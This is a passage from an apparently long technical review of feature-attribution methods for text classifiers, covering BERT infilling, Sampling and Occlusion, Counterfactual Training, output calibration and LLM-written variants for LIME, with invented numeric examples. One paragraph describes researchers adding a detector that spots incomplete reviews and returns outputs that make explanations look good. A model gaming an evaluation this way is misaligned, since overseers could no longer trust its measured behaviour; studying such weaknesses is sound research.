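Infilling several words at once may create a new kind of leakage. Suppose a classifier's output depends on "stepping" but not on "stone". If LIME hides "stepping" but keeps "stone", BERT will almost certainly put "stepping" back. If LIME hides both, BERT may fill in something else, which lowers the output. The output is then higher on average when "stone" is present, so the surrogate gives "stone" a positive score even though the classifier doesn't use it. Pham and colleagues did not test for this.

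### How much broken text matters

Infilling helped when many words were missing but not when one was. Pham and colleagues explain this by how much each procedure harms the classifier. They measured the drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change to the text | Treebank | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced with BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
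| Many words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

They conclude that one missing word rarely does enough damage to need repair. This explanation seems sensible, but accuracy changes only when the label flips. Deleting "film" from "great film" leaves the label positive, yet "film" still gets a score of 0.20. Removing a comma from "It's also, clearly, great fun" would not affect accuracy either. Small errors in the output can still cause neutral words to be highlighted.

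The last row also overstates the effect of bad grammar. LIME's samples are missing about half their words, including many that carry sentiment, so some of the 16 points are due to lost evidence. Comparing these samples with filled versions that contain no sentiment words would separate the two effects.

Whether erasing words makes a text off-distribution may depend heavily on how the classifier was trained. *Double Trouble* studied BERT models trained on labelled examples of each task. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared two versions of Gemma, a small open language model, on news texts. It counted an altered text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99 percent of the originals. For a version trained on the task, only 2 to 3 percent of texts with erased words were off-distribution. For a version trained to follow general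 instructions, the share was between 12 and 60 percent, depending on how the researchers chose the words. Using generated replacements instead kept that share between 4 and 7 percent. Deleting a few words may therefore be much riskier when the classifier is a general chat model with a prompt.

### Information or use

Defenders of infilling can answer the main objection by saying that a predictable word *should* score near zero. Harbecke argues that a word adds hardly any information if the context already makes it predictable. Anyone who has read the rest of the sentence about director Sprecher knows that the missing word is "stepping", so seeing it changes nothing. Covert and colleagues give this view some theoretical support by linking information theory to averaging over likely values of a removed feature. On this view, the check with random weights would be unfair, since no classifier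 can make a predictable word informative.

This is a good defence of the formula, but it changes the explanation's purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared Shapley values that fill in likely values given the known features with Shapley values that ignore correlations between features. They trained a model on health data, excluding body mass index, to predict deaths. Filling in likely values still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with waist size and other measurements that the model did use.

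Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. In a simulation with gene data, filling in likely values recovered more of the genes that determined the outcome. For people refused a loan, ignoring the correlations was much better at identifying what they would have to change to lower their predicted risk. Chen and colleagues recommend scores that are true to the model for most model explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two kinds of Shapley values agree only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence never are.

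By that standard, infilling is a poor way to find out whether a classifier uses a predictable word. When it replaces only one word, though, it can't repeat the mistake with body mass index, because if the classifier ignores "film", every replacement gives the same output and "film" scores exactly 0. A high score shows that the classifier reacts to the choice of word in that position, although the cause may be an odd replacement such as "news". A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be ignoring "film" or BERT may have predicted it.

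## Changing the neighbouring words before scoring: Sampling and Occlusion

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). While infilling replaces "film" and keeps "great", SOC keeps "film" and has a language model rewrite the words around it. It then masks "film" in each version and averages the drops. If "film" matters only beside "great", the average drop should shrink, because most versions no longer contain "great".

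### Contextual decomposition, the forerunner

SOC grew out of contextual decomposition, a method for LSTM networks described in *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018). Contextual decomposition follows a phrase through the network without removing any words, and splits the numbers at every step into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves other words. The phrase's score is the phrase-only part at the final layer.

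Murdoch and colleagues wanted to find words whose sentiment differs from that of the surrounding phrase. One Yelp review contains "used to be my favorite", which is negative even though "favorite" is a strongly positive word. Leave-one-out and three other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

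Jin and colleagues object that the phrase's part still depends on the other words. Many steps in a network apply a non-linear function σ, so the contributions don't simply add up. With β for the phrase's part and γ for the rest, and leaving out a constant term, contextual decomposition passes on

β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)]

Suppose σ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and β is 1. Then β′ is 1 when γ is 0, but only 0.5 when γ is −2. The same phrase can therefore get different scores in different sentences.

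### Non-additivity and context independence

Jin and colleagues argue that a phrase's score should have two properties. Non-additivity means that the score should not be the sum of the words' scores, since a sum cannot show what changes when the words combine. Context independence means that the score should stay the same when other words in the sentence change.

They need context independence to measure interactions. For two neighbouring phrases, they define

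interaction = score of both together − score of the first − score of the second

The formula gives the wrong result if the score for "great" already includes the effect of standing next to "film". Leave-one-out scores "great film" at 0.45, "great" at 0.45 and "film" at 0.20, so the formula gives 0.45 − 0.45 − 0.20 = −0.20, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. Scoring each word without the other gives 0.25 for "great" and 0 for "film", and the formula then gives the correct 0.45 − 0.25 − 0 = +0.20.

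Their example is "not interesting". Suppose a classifier's raw sentiment score is 0 for an empty text, −1 for "not", +2 for "interesting" and −3 for "not interesting". These numbers are invented, and positive ones mean positive sentiment.

| Explanation | "not" | "interesting" | "not interesting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Shapley values | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Hierarchical | −1 | +2 | −3 |

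Leave-one-out makes "interesting" look like a negative word, because the text becomes less negative without it. Shapley values divide the −3 between the two words, and here "interesting" gets 0. The hierarchical explanation scores each word without the other and then scores the phrase. It shows "interesting" as a positive word in a negative phrase, with an interaction of −4.

Building a hierarchy requires a rule for which words to combine first. Jin and colleagues use the parse trees that come with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For texts without a tree, they use a clustering procedure from *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018). The procedure starts with single words and repeatedly joins the groups that interact most strongly.

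### How SOC calculates a score

To score a word or phrase p in a text x, SOC goes through these steps:

1. Have a language model rewrite the N words around p, keeping p and the rest of the text.
2. Run the classifier on the new version.
3. Replace p with padding symbols and run the classifier again.
4. Repeat this for K versions and average the differences.

Jin and colleagues call the quantity that this estimates the N-context-independent importance:

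φ(p, x) = E[ s(x₋δ; x̂δ) − s(x₋δ \ p; x̂δ) ]

Here s is the classifier's raw score, x₋δ is the text without the N words around p, and x̂δ is a set of words that replace them. "\ p" means that p is masked, and E is the average over all possible replacements, weighted by their probability under the language model.

With N = 0, Sampling and Occlusion is ordinary occlusion. If N covers the whole sentence, the score no longer depends on the original context. Jin and colleagues chose N = 10 and K = 20 as a compromise between quality and speed. Scoring each word or phrase then requires running the classifier 40 times, and the hierarchy adds many phrases to score.

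The language model was a small LSTM trained on the same texts as the classifier. Averaging over real sentences that contain the phrase would not require a language model, but most long phrases occur only once.

### "Film" with different neighbours

Suppose the language model writes "great", "new" or "dull" before "film" with equal probability, and that masking "film" has the same effect as deleting it. The numbers are again invented.

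| Version | Probability of "positive" | With "film" masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great film" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| "new film" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| "dull film" | 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.17 |

The average drop is 0.03 / 3 = 0.01. "Film" makes "great" more clearly positive and "dull" more clearly negative, so the two effects almost cancel.

"Great" keeps its importance because masking it still lowers the probability by 0.45 if the language model replaces "film" with an equally suitable noun, such as "book" or "meal". SOC then gives "great" a score of 0.45 and "film" a score of 0.01, which assigns nearly all of the interaction to the word that carries the sentiment. The score for "great" would be lower if the language model also replaced "film" with "disappointment".

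The cancellation depends on a balanced mix of neighbours. If the language model samples "great" 60 percent of the time, "new" 30 percent and "dull" 10 percent, the score for "film" rises to 0.103, about half of its leave-one-out score. Such an imbalance could easily occur if most training reviews are positive, or if the unchanged text is full of praise. In Jin and colleagues' example, which scores "very" in "The film is very interesting", the sampled replacements for "interesting" are "well", "good", "funny" and "dark", three of which are favourable.

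Random sampling adds noise. With 20 versions drawn from the balanced mix, the typical error in the score for "film" is about 0.03, which is larger than the score itself.

An effect that is the same in every version doesn't cancel either. If the classifier has learned that favourable reviewers tend to write "film", and this adds 0.05 whatever the neighbours are, the score rises to 0.06, as it should. But the score also rises to 0.06 if the classifier lowers its output by 0.05 whenever a text contains a padding symbol. Changing the neighbours therefore cannot separate the classifier's use of "film" from its reaction to the gap. Jin and colleagues also considered filling the gap with sampled words, but found no evidence that this improved the results.

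### Tests on LSTM and BERT classifiers

Jin and colleagues explained the predictions of a one-layer LSTM and a BERT model on the Treebank, Yelp reviews and TACRED, where the task is to identify how two people or organisations are related. They measured two correlations. The word correlation compares each word's importance score with its fixed weight in a linear classifier. The phrase correlation compares phrase scores with annotators' sentiment ratings of phrases in the Treebank, which the classifiers had not seen in training.

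The results on the Treebank were:

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

"Phrase alone" feeds the classifier only the word or phrase and uses its output as the score. GradSHAP estimates Shapley values from how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. SCD, the other method Jin and colleagues proposed, is a version of contextual decomposition that averages over sampled neighbouring words at each non-linear step.

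SOC had a large advantage on BERT but only a small one on the LSTM. The pattern was similar on Yelp, where SOC raised the word correlation from 0.38 to 0.70 on BERT and from 0.69 to 0.77 on the LSTM. Feeding the LSTM the word alone did slightly better, at 0.79. On TACRED, the gain over occlusion was larger for the LSTM (0.58 to 0.74) than for BERT (0.76 to 0.80).

Leakage onto neutral words should lower the word correlation, because a linear classifier should give most of them small weights. But the correlation also favours SOC by design, because the linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every sentence. A method that averages over contexts should therefore match it better, whether or not it is more faithful to the neural network.

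In another comparison, Jin and colleagues averaged each method's scores for a word over all its occurrences in the test sentences, which partly corrects for this. Occlusion then reached 0.29 on BERT, still far below SOC's 0.63, but 0.72 on the LSTM, close to SOC's 0.74. Much of SOC's small advantage on the LSTM may therefore come from averaging alone. Something else seems to help on BERT, although averaging does little for words that occur only once or twice.

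Jin and colleagues also tested SOC on a classifier with unreliable outputs on fragments. They trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with the wrong labels. It classified sentences as accurately as before, but the word correlation for feeding in words alone fell to −0.38, while the correlation for SOC stayed above 0.60. This is good evidence that SOC depends less on how a classifier handles isolated words. In the "great film" example, SOC doesn't need a sensible output for "great" alone.

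People also ranked explanations by how much each made them want to trust the model, with 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst. For BERT on the Treebank, SOC averaged 2.77, SCD 2.64, an extended version of contextual decomposition 2.40 and GradSHAP 2.19. SOC's lead over the last two was statistically significant. For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD came first with 3.23 and SOC second with 2.80. These rankings measure plausibility at most, and they did not include ordinary occlusion.

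### Later comparisons

In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) recomputed the two Treebank correlations on another BERT classifier, using only the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores. SOC reached 0.77 for words and 0.79 for phrases, compared with 0.43 and 0.64 for a form of occlusion that replaces words with underscores. Their own method reached 0.81 and 0.84.

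That method is much simpler than SOC. It replaces every word outside the word or phrase being scored with an underscore, then subtracts the output for a text of only underscores. If underscores behave like missing words, it gives "great" 0.25, "film" 0 and "great film" 0.45. Its success is a little surprising, because Jin and colleagues had found that sampling the neighbouring words worked much better than replacing them with padding. The choice of placeholder may explain some of the difference. The main comparison also uses only extreme scores, which makes it less informative about neutral words, though Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other ranges.

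*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) compares SOC with Shapley values and two gradient methods on English and Italian BERT classifiers. It recommends SOC and Shapley values as plausible and faithful. In "You are a smart woman", which the English classifier wrongly labelled misogynous, SOC gave "woman" a score of 0.52 and "smart" only 0.03. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 48 percentage points, while deleting "smart" changed it by less than one. SOC and deletion agree here, so the example doesn't show that SOC prevents leakage. The recommendation is also based on only a handful of examples, and Attanasio and colleagues judged the plausibility themselves.

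Both comparisons used BERT, so they don't show how well SOC works on the much larger language models that people now use as classifiers.

### An average over other sentences

The main objection to SOC is that it measures the average effect of a word like "film" across many contexts, whereas someone who asks why a classifier called a review positive wants to know how "film" affected that result. Jin and colleagues accept that context independence makes their method a kind of global explanation, one that describes a model's general behaviour.

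A word's score can therefore miss an effect that the classifier really uses. This may have happened with another sentence from Attanasio and colleagues, "Ann is in the kitchen", which the classifier labelled misogynous. Deleting "Ann" lowered the probability by 40 points and deleting "kitchen" lowered it by 24, but SOC gave "kitchen" only a quarter of the score of "Ann" (0.07 against 0.28). Shapley values gave the two words equal scores. "Kitchen" is harmless in most sentences, so averaging over other neighbours could well have removed most of its effect. But the deletions may also have exaggerated that effect, and we can't tell from one sentence which score is better.

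Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) made use of this property in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Their BERT classifiers often labelled harmless texts as hate speech because they contained words like "black" or "Muslim". During training, they penalised the classifier for giving these words large importance scores, which they calculated with either SOC or ordinary occlusion. They tested the resulting classifiers on posts from the social network Gab and on New York Times articles, nearly all of which contained no hate speech. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier found.

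| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Weak SOC penalty | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Strong SOC penalty | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The strong SOC penalty prevented false alarms about as well as the occlusion penalty, and it seems to have harmed hate speech detection less. The difference in F1 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is only suggestive. Kennedy and colleagues attribute it to the classifier still being able to use a word together with its context under a penalty on SOC scores. If so, a classifier can give a word an average score near zero and still rely on it in particular sentences.

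Jin and colleagues reply that the higher levels of the hierarchy show these context effects. BERT gave a negative label to a review that compares a film to "a breath of fresh air" but adds that only receptive viewers will feel this. SOC marked "a breath of fresh air" as positive, and the scores for longer phrases show how the rest of the sentence changes this. As a phrase grows, fewer neighbours remain for the language model to rewrite. The whole sentence has none, so its score is the difference between BERT's output for the sentence and its output for a row of padding symbols.

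The reply works for some effects. Suppose a classifier gives "great film" 0.95 but "great movie" only 0.80, and the language model produces "film" and "movie" equally often after "great". Masking "great" lowers the probability by 0.45 with "film" and by 0.30 with "movie", so "great" scores 0.375. "Film" still scores 0.01 and the phrase scores 0.45, so the interaction is 0.45 − 0.375 − 0.01 = 0.065. The hierarchy shows that this pair is more positive than its words usually are. However, a reader who looks only at the word scores would miss this, and the interaction doesn't reveal that choosing "film" over "movie" causes it. With 20 samples, 0.065 is also less than twice the typical error.

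SOC also scores only runs of adjacent words, a limitation that *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) points out. If "not" is at the start of a long sentence and "interesting" is at the end, any phrase it scores that contains both also contains every word between them.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, argue that an interaction between two phrases depends closely on its context. Their method, HEDGE, builds a different kind of hierarchy by starting with the whole sentence and repeatedly splitting it where the interaction is weakest, taking nearby parts of the sentence into account. For the negative review "a waste of good performance", it picks out "waste of good" as the most important phrase and shows that the other words outweigh "good". But HEDGE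 then scores each chosen phrase from the classifier's output for that phrase alone. A score for "film" would depend on how the classifier handles a one-word text, which is the weakness that the LSTM with wrongly labelled words exposed.

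## Training the classifier to read incomplete text: Hase, Xie and Bansal's 2021 study

Infilling, like Sampling and Occlusion, changes the texts given to the classifier. Hase and colleagues instead change the classifier by adding texts with missing words to its training data. An input such as "great" followed by a gap is then no longer off-distribution, so researchers can keep using ordinary leave-one-out or LIME.

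### Why the random seed can affect a score

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two classifiers trained with different seeds usually agree on complete reviews, because both learned from the same labelled ones. But neither was trained on fragments, so their outputs on fragments can differ much more.

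Suppose two such classifiers both give "great film" 0.95, but the first gives "great" 0.75 and the second gives it 0.90. The leave-one-out score for "film" is then 0.20 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second, although both give the complete text the same value.

Hase and colleagues make the same argument about the model's prior, the tendencies a network has because of its design and training settings rather than its data. They call explanations "socially misaligned" if the seed or the prior determines part of a score, because readers then get a different kind of information from the one they expect.

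They took the term from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, which studies systems in which one component selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers assume the meaning of the selected words matters, but the selection could also encode the label in its pattern, for example by picking commas for one class and full stops for the other. For three such systems, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words in Treebank sentences. Its accuracy was between 52 and 63 percent, where chance was 50.

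There is good evidence that a classifier's behaviour on complete texts is a poor guide to its behaviour on fragments. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) compared two models that predicted complete strings of binary symbols equally well. The correct final symbol depended on which symbol was in the majority, so predictions based on just a few symbols should have been uncertain. Only the model trained with missing symbols made predictions that reflected this uncertainty.

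In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced a more extreme case. They added a detector that recognised incomplete film reviews and returned whatever probability would make the explanation look good. The classifier's F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4, but the average drop in probability after removing the highlighted words went from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random ones.

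Showing that the seed distorts real explanations in this way is harder. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. For BERT on the Treebank, the top quarter of tokens by Shapley value overlapped by 63 percent, even though they compared only texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction. In a 20-token sentence, about four of the top five tokens would be the same.

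However, the overlap was also 63 percent for a gradient method, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the intact text. That method removes no words, so off-distribution inputs can't be the whole explanation. Zafar and colleagues suggest that reviews often contain several words that support the same label. So two equally accurate classifiers could actually rely on different words.

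Hase and colleagues trained ten classifiers with different seeds for each condition, but they did not measure whether their remedy made the classifiers' word scores agree more closely. They admit that they cannot guarantee the remedy removes the influence of the seed and the prior.

### The training change

They call the remedy Counterfactual Training. For each batch of training texts, it goes through these steps:

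1. Copy every text in the batch.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens.
3. Choose the tokens to keep at random and remove the others, using the removal method that the explanations will use later.
4. Give each copy the same label as the full text.
5. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.

Removing the words that a real explanation picks would better match how the classifier is later used, but finding those words can take up to 1,000 runs of the classifier per text. Hase and colleagues tried this only in the last round of training. It still took a lot of computation, and the resulting classifiers sometimes seemed less robust than those trained on random removals.

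A positive review keeps its label even if the only word left in the shortened copy is "dull". The supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* defends this choice by arguing that the classifier can detect that words are missing, and that an ideal classifier would learn how likely each label is given the words that remain. If 93 percent of the training texts reduced to "great" are positive, the best output for "great" is a 0.93 probability of positive.

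Suppose that training raises the output for "great" from 0.75 to 0.93 and leaves the other outputs in the "great film" example unchanged. The scores for "film" become:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Averaging over two-word windows | 0.325 | 0.235 |

"Great" keeps its leave-one-out score of 0.45. Window averaging still gives "film" a high score because one of its two windows also removes "great", and no change to the classifier can prevent that.

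Training on incomplete text doesn't remove genuine interactions between words. If "great" is ambiguous in the training reviews, and only 75 percent of the texts reduced to it are positive, then the classifier's output for "great" alone should stay at 0.75 and "film" should still score 0.20. A score that disappears after training therefore probably came from an unfamiliar fragment, while one that remains is more likely to reflect an interaction or real use of the word.

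However, the classifier was trained only on complete texts and on copies that keep at most half of their tokens. Leave-one-out removes a single word, which keeps 95 percent of a 20-word review, and the training data has no texts like that. LIME's samples are much closer to the training data.

Training on incomplete text lowered accuracy slightly, by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and from 92.9 to 92.4 percent on the Treebank.

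### Comparing five ways to remove words

Hase and colleagues also asked which removal method disturbs a classifier least. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on the Treebank, and ten of each on SNLI, the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, chosen the same way for every method, and measured the loss of accuracy. The five methods were a mask token, a zero vector, slicing out (deletion), marginalising (averaging over likely replacements) and attention masking, which hides the removed tokens from the network but keeps the others in their original positions.

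For ordinary classifiers, attention masking and the mask token worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa on SNLI, and by up to 2.4 and 4.7 points on the Treebank. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on the Treebank. Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The last result seems to conflict with the finding by Pham and colleagues that using BERT to replace a word does no more harm than deleting it. But they changed one word at a time, and a language model that has to guess half a review can easily reverse its sentiment. The comparison was also unfair to marginalising. According to the supplement, the other four methods used a majority vote over ten versions of each text with different tokens missing. With half the tokens missing from each version, almost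 every word is visible in at least one version. Marginalising was so slow that its prediction was based on only one version.

Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the classifier, because a fluent replacement such as "dull film" may be familiar and still produce the wrong label. The test also removed at least a fifth of each text, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing a single word.

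Hase and colleagues then repeated the test with Counterfactual Training, using BERT on SNLI and every method except marginalising, which would have made training too slow. Accuracy on incomplete texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the methods almost disappeared. They reported only one significant difference, a gap of 2.2 points between attention masking and zero vectors when 80 percent of the tokens were removed. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to guess labels from weak clues rather than learning to handle gaps.

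Hase, Xie and Bansal recommend attention masking or the mask token for ordinary classifiers. For classifiers that will be explained, they recommend Counterfactual Training with either of those methods or with slicing out, which means deleting the words. They therefore accept deletion, LIME's default for text, only after Counterfactual Training.

### Explaining a changed classifier

Retraining changes the classifier, even if its accuracy stays nearly the same. On short Treebank sentences, hiding the best possible sets of words lowered the probability by 56.3 points before retraining and by 49.3 points after.

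The change was larger on SNLI when Hase and colleagues searched for small sets of words to keep. Given only the best sets from a random search, ordinary classifiers were 1.5 points more confident than on the full text, while retrained ones were 15.4 points less confident. This suggests that ordinary classifiers are overconfident on some fragments, as Feng and colleagues had found. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring an ordinary classifier on the grounds that it looks easier to explain.

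These tests cannot show whether the retrained classifiers also use different words in complete texts, though they may well do so. When "great" is missing from a training copy, the classifier must predict from the remaining words. If favourable reviewers write "film" slightly more often than "movie", it can learn to use that difference. Training meant to stop explanations from highlighting "film" by mistake could therefore make the classifier rely on "film" more. The higher score for "film" would then be correct for the retrained classifier but not for the original.

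This matters less if the retrained classifier replaces the old one in use, but often that isn't possible. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* uses leave-one-out because it needs only a model's predictions, which companies can get from an outside provider without access to training.

Hsia and colleagues object more fundamentally to remedies for off-distribution inputs. They argue that explanations are supposed to describe how a classifier handles real documents, and that making fragments familiar to the classifier doesn't justify studying fragments instead. Hase and colleagues defend their remedy on the grounds that it makes the scores depend more on what the classifier learned from data. But this doesn't explain why the output for "great" alone should matter to someone who asks about "great film".

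### Later models that accept missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, closed the gap in the training data by including texts with only a word or two missing. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on 16 datasets and masked half the texts in each batch, choosing at random what share of each one to mask, from 0 to 100 percent. Performance on complete texts did not fall, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two artificial question-answering tasks.

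Madsen and colleagues checked the result in two ways. First, they masked every token. Ordinary classifiers then did worse than always choosing the most common label, while the specially trained ones matched that baseline. Second, they ran a statistical test that compares the network's internal values for a masked text with those for other masked texts. Partly masked texts consistently passed as familiar only after the special training. They note that such a test can detect unfamiliar texts but cannot prove that a text is familiar.

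With these classifiers, leave-one-out was one of the most faithful methods. Madsen and colleagues repeatedly masked the most important remaining words and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking. On the Treebank, leave-one-out scored 51.6, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the text. A direct search for the most damaging order in which to mask words scored 56.4. The test favours leave-one-out because it masks words. Madsen and colleagues consider the test invalid for ordinary classifiers and didn't run it on them, so the result doesn't show how much the training improved the explanations.

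Others retrain only a copy of the classifier and use it to judge explanations of the original. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tested this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On one set of images, the usual test without retraining ranked the noisier explanations higher, and their version mostly corrected this. On the Treebank with an LSTM, the usual test already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Incomplete text may therefore do little harm when telling good explanations from very noisy ones, which is much easier than deciding whether one neutral word deserves its score.

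For large language models that follow instructions, Madsen and colleagues suggest explaining the gaps in the prompt. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with prompts that state that a text can contain redacted words and show how they are marked. This needs no training, but a model may still treat the redaction itself as a clue.

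Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. With z for the list of raw class scores on an incomplete text, their method, MCal, computes

corrected scores = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete text as often and as confidently as possible. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words.

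MCal often did as well as retraining or better in tests on medical images, tables and, using Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions. A single correction for all shares of missing input usually did worse. The measure used in these tests compares how often the model predicts each class on complete and incomplete inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers tested the quality of LIME and Shapley explanations only on brain scans.

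MCal should help most when removing any word has a similar effect. If any missing word lowers the log-odds by 0.5, every neutral word gets a leave-one-out score of 0.5, and adding 0.5 to the outputs for incomplete texts removes that score. But the correction depends only on the model's output and how much text is missing, so it cannot correct an error that occurs only when the noun that "great" modifies is missing. MCal also requires the raw class scores, which some language model providers do not release.

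## Writing fluent variants with a large language model: LIME-LLM

Retraining a classifier or correcting its outputs makes fragments less harmful, but the explanation still depends on them. Other methods keep LIME's linear surrogate but replace its altered copies with complete sentences, so that the classifier receives text like its training data. LIME-LLM, from January 2026, has a large language model write these sentences, which earlier methods built from real reviews.

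### Variants built from real reviews

*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) presented two such methods. Both start from real reviews that resemble the text but have the opposite predicted label, and gradually turn them into the text.

XPROA does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into text. It moves in small steps from the numbers for an opposite review to those for the original, and decodes each step into a sentence. XPROB uses no neural network and instead takes one word at a time from the original and inserts it into the opposite review where it best fits the words on either side, according to counts from 20,000 reviews. Both methods then fit a linear surrogate to up to 400 variants.

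The main example is "the desserts were very bland", which a classifier labelled negative with a probability of 0.99. LIME gave "bland" the highest score of the five words, but the score was low for such a confident prediction. XPROA and XPROB both made "bland" dominant.

LIME's trouble with short texts is more likely to come from how the classifier scores fragments than from having too few different variants to learn from, as Cai and colleagues think. Five words allow 32 combinations, and the surrogate has only six numbers to fit, so LIME can try every combination many times over. But if the classifier already gives "the desserts were very" a high probability of being negative, adding "bland" can't raise it much, and a low score for "bland" accurately reflects that. The classifier's outputs on the fragments would settle this, but the study doesn't give them.

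The realistic variants also exposed two neutral words that the classifier misused. It labelled "the sausage were very good" negative, and it gave "the rooms were very good" a probability of only 0.56 of being positive, compared with 0.91 for the same sentence about desserts and 0.93 for beers. Each word appeared fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews. "Sausage" appeared more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "rooms" twice as often. The bad grammar of "sausage were" may have contributed to the first result, but "rooms were" is correct. LIME could not have found either word because it only deletes words from the original sentence, which contained neither.

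Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, developed XPROB further and reported a test that comes close to "great film". They combined 20 strong adjectives with ten nouns, such as "soup" and "pizza", that the classifier rated close to 0.5 when it saw them alone. They put each of the 200 pairs into five short templates, including "The soup is great". The average size of the scores was:

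| Method | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.441 | 0.043 |
| XPROA | 0.441 | 0.035 |
| XPROB | 0.551 | 0.019 |

LIME gave the noun about a tenth as much importance as the adjective, and XPROB gave it about a thirtieth. The test is easy, though, because it used the adjectives that the classifier classified most confidently on their own, which left little room for a noun to strengthen the prediction. In the invented example, by contrast, "film" gets its importance because "great" alone is ambiguous.

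Some of XPROB's variants are also unrealistic, such as "desserts were the very bland" and "were the very bland: desserts" for the dessert review. XPROA produces better sentences but depends heavily on its autoencoder. When Cai and colleagues used a different type of autoencoder, the variants for "stay the hell away from this book" included "where is jamie lee s a?", which shares no words with the original.

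### Why free paraphrases confuse a linear surrogate

Large language models made it much easier to produce fluent variants. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) used one to write new sentences close to the original, including words that the original doesn't contain. They also made sure the variants covered all the classes, because the fragments of a strongly positive review may all be positive, and then they give little information about what would change the label.

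The drawback is that a paraphrase changes several words at once. Suppose the language model rewrites "great film" as "dull movie", and the classifier's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.07. A linear surrogate can fit these two texts perfectly however it divides the drop of 0.88 between "great" and "film". LIME's penalty on large weights favours an equal split, so "film" scores about 0.44.

More paraphrases of the same kind wouldn't help, because "great" and "film" would still always appear or disappear together. One variant that changes only "great" is enough to separate their effects. If "dull film" gets 0.08, the surrogate has to give "film" 0.01 and "great" 0.87.

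This is confounding, in which two possible causes vary together. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* deals with it for broader concepts in a text by prompting a language model to change one concept and keep the confounding ones unchanged.

### How LIME-LLM produces its variants

LIME-LLM applies the same discipline to single words. For each text, it goes through these steps:

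1. Ask a language model for 20 variants in a single prompt. Each variant has its own mask, a list of which words to keep and which to replace.
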